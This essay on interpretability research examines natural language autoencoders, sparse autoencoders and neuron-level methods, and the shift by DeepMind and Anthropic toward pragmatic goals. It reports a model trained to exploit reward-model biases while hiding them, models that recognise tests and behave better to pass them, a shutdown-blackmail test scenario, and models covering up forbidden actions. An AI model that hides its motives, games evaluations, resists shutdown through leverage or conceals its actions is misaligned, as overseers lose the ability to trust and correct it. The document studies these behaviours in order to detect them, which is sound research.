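A person who asks why a model acted as it did usually wants to know what made the difference. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools for reading activations help with this, by having an AI system predict whether a change to a model's instructions would change its behaviour. The system predicted no better with natural language autoencoders, or with either of two other tools, than with the transcript alone. When a change did affect the model's behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

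Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they revisited misleading hints, using an autoencoder to judge whether a hint had caused a small model's wrong answer. The autoencoder's performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of their attempts to improve it helped. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

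If so, the bank would do better to experiment. To find out whether two late payments led to a refusal, it could remove them from the file and run the model again, much as Burrell removed words from an email. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the bank would need to run each version many times and compare how often the model recommended refusal. The comparison would give the applicant a better-supported reason than the model's own explanation or a description of its activations, though it would not show how the model used the late payments.

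### Finding a motive that researchers had planted

Examining a model's internals is more useful when nobody knows what to ask it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about 52 supposed biases in the *reward model*, the program that scores a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the language model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

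An AI auditor then questioned the model and tried to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the tool but could not search the training data. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other ways of looking inside the model. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read its activations and found text describing this as a known bias of reward models.

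This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If each audit had an independent 12% chance of success, ten audits would have a 72% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.88¹⁰). But they could produce up to ten different reports, and someone would need another way to tell which was right. In this experiment, the researchers could tell because they had planted the answer.

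The result also depended on which layer the tool was trained on and which documents the auditor could search. The output of a tool trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the reward model behind them. When the auditor could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, it often found the invented documents directly, so the tool added no benefit.

Activations can contain information that a model does not give in its answers. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by comparing the trained models' activations with those of the original models. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. For most wordings of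 the question, it did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the essays alone, so the small model's failure was partly a lack of skill.

### Models that recognise a test

Tested reliability can replace understanding only if a model behaves in use as it does in tests. In Anthropic's usual tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour fell to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

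Anthropic's researchers compared the model's responses to two contrasting prompts and found a pattern in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They could not have learned this from the original test score of 0%. Subtracting the pattern might also disturb the model in other ways, so the model may not misbehave at this rate in real use. But the result does show that the original score was not good evidence of safety.

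Some models show signs of recognising a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail him. In one run it did not blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The autoencoder found similar signs in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding, 26% of problems in a widely used programming benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations with users.

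The researchers read activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test, so reading more points would have raised these percentages. To check the measure, they made the test prompts more realistic, which tended to lower the percentages. They also strengthened or weakened the internal pattern associated with testing, and the percentages rose or fell as expected.

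Šekrst and Geld object that this does not show that the model believes it is being tested, because the activations might only reflect how artificial the prompt is. Their objection matters more for deciding whether models have beliefs than for deciding whether to rely on a test. If the model's internal state differs between tests and real use, and the difference affects its behaviour, the test result may not hold in real use, whether or not that state counts as a belief. The case for looking inside is therefore stronger for these models than for the loan scorer, which cannot recognise a test.

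### Two laboratories change their aims

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* had hoped to take neural networks apart and explain completely how they work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. The field's two best-known industrial teams have since turned to more limited goals.

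When Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed with progress towards complete explanations, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*, which break each activation down into a few recurring patterns that researchers can try to name. Reconstructing the activations from these patterns always left some error, and nobody knew how much was acceptable. The team had also expected classifiers built from the patterns to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

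Sparse autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods usually worked better when researchers knew what they wanted to study. For example, the pattern that exposed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in tests came from a single pair of prompts. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a concrete task, such as finding a planted motive, and trying the simplest methods first. They do not rule out an eventual complete explanation, and they do not want everyone to stop looking for one.

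Anthropic's team described a similar change in December 2026. Lindsey puts more weight on immediate needs. Models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. The models' written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence as they do more without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read activations directly. Complete explanations have proved hard to get, while turning activations into text is working better. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

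Some researchers think the field abandoned the older programme too soon. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had found that single *neurons*, the small units that make up a network, responded to unrelated things such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily and that nobody could understand them neuron by neuron. Cammarata blames flaws in the design of early networks and weak tools for studying them. When he retrained an early image model with ordinary improvements to its design, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before.

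Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, have one main job if a neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model. He calls his view a working hypothesis and says the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to may not explain a particular answer, just as knowing every word's weight did not settle why Burrell's filter had blocked one email.

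Some evidence suggests that individual neurons are useful in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received extra training.

Others object to the new emphasis on quick results. One reader argued on the Alignment Forum that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that researchers who must justify their work by its likely impact may miss discoveries of that kind. Another reader answered that most progress comes in small steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that researchers who are judged only by results on practical tasks will stop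 trying to understand how models work. Its example is natural language autoencoders, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of the resulting text.

The older methods are also useful for checking the newer ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the computation, as they had done for the sum of 36 and 59. Without such a check, they would have had much less reason to believe the autoencoder's plausible explanation.
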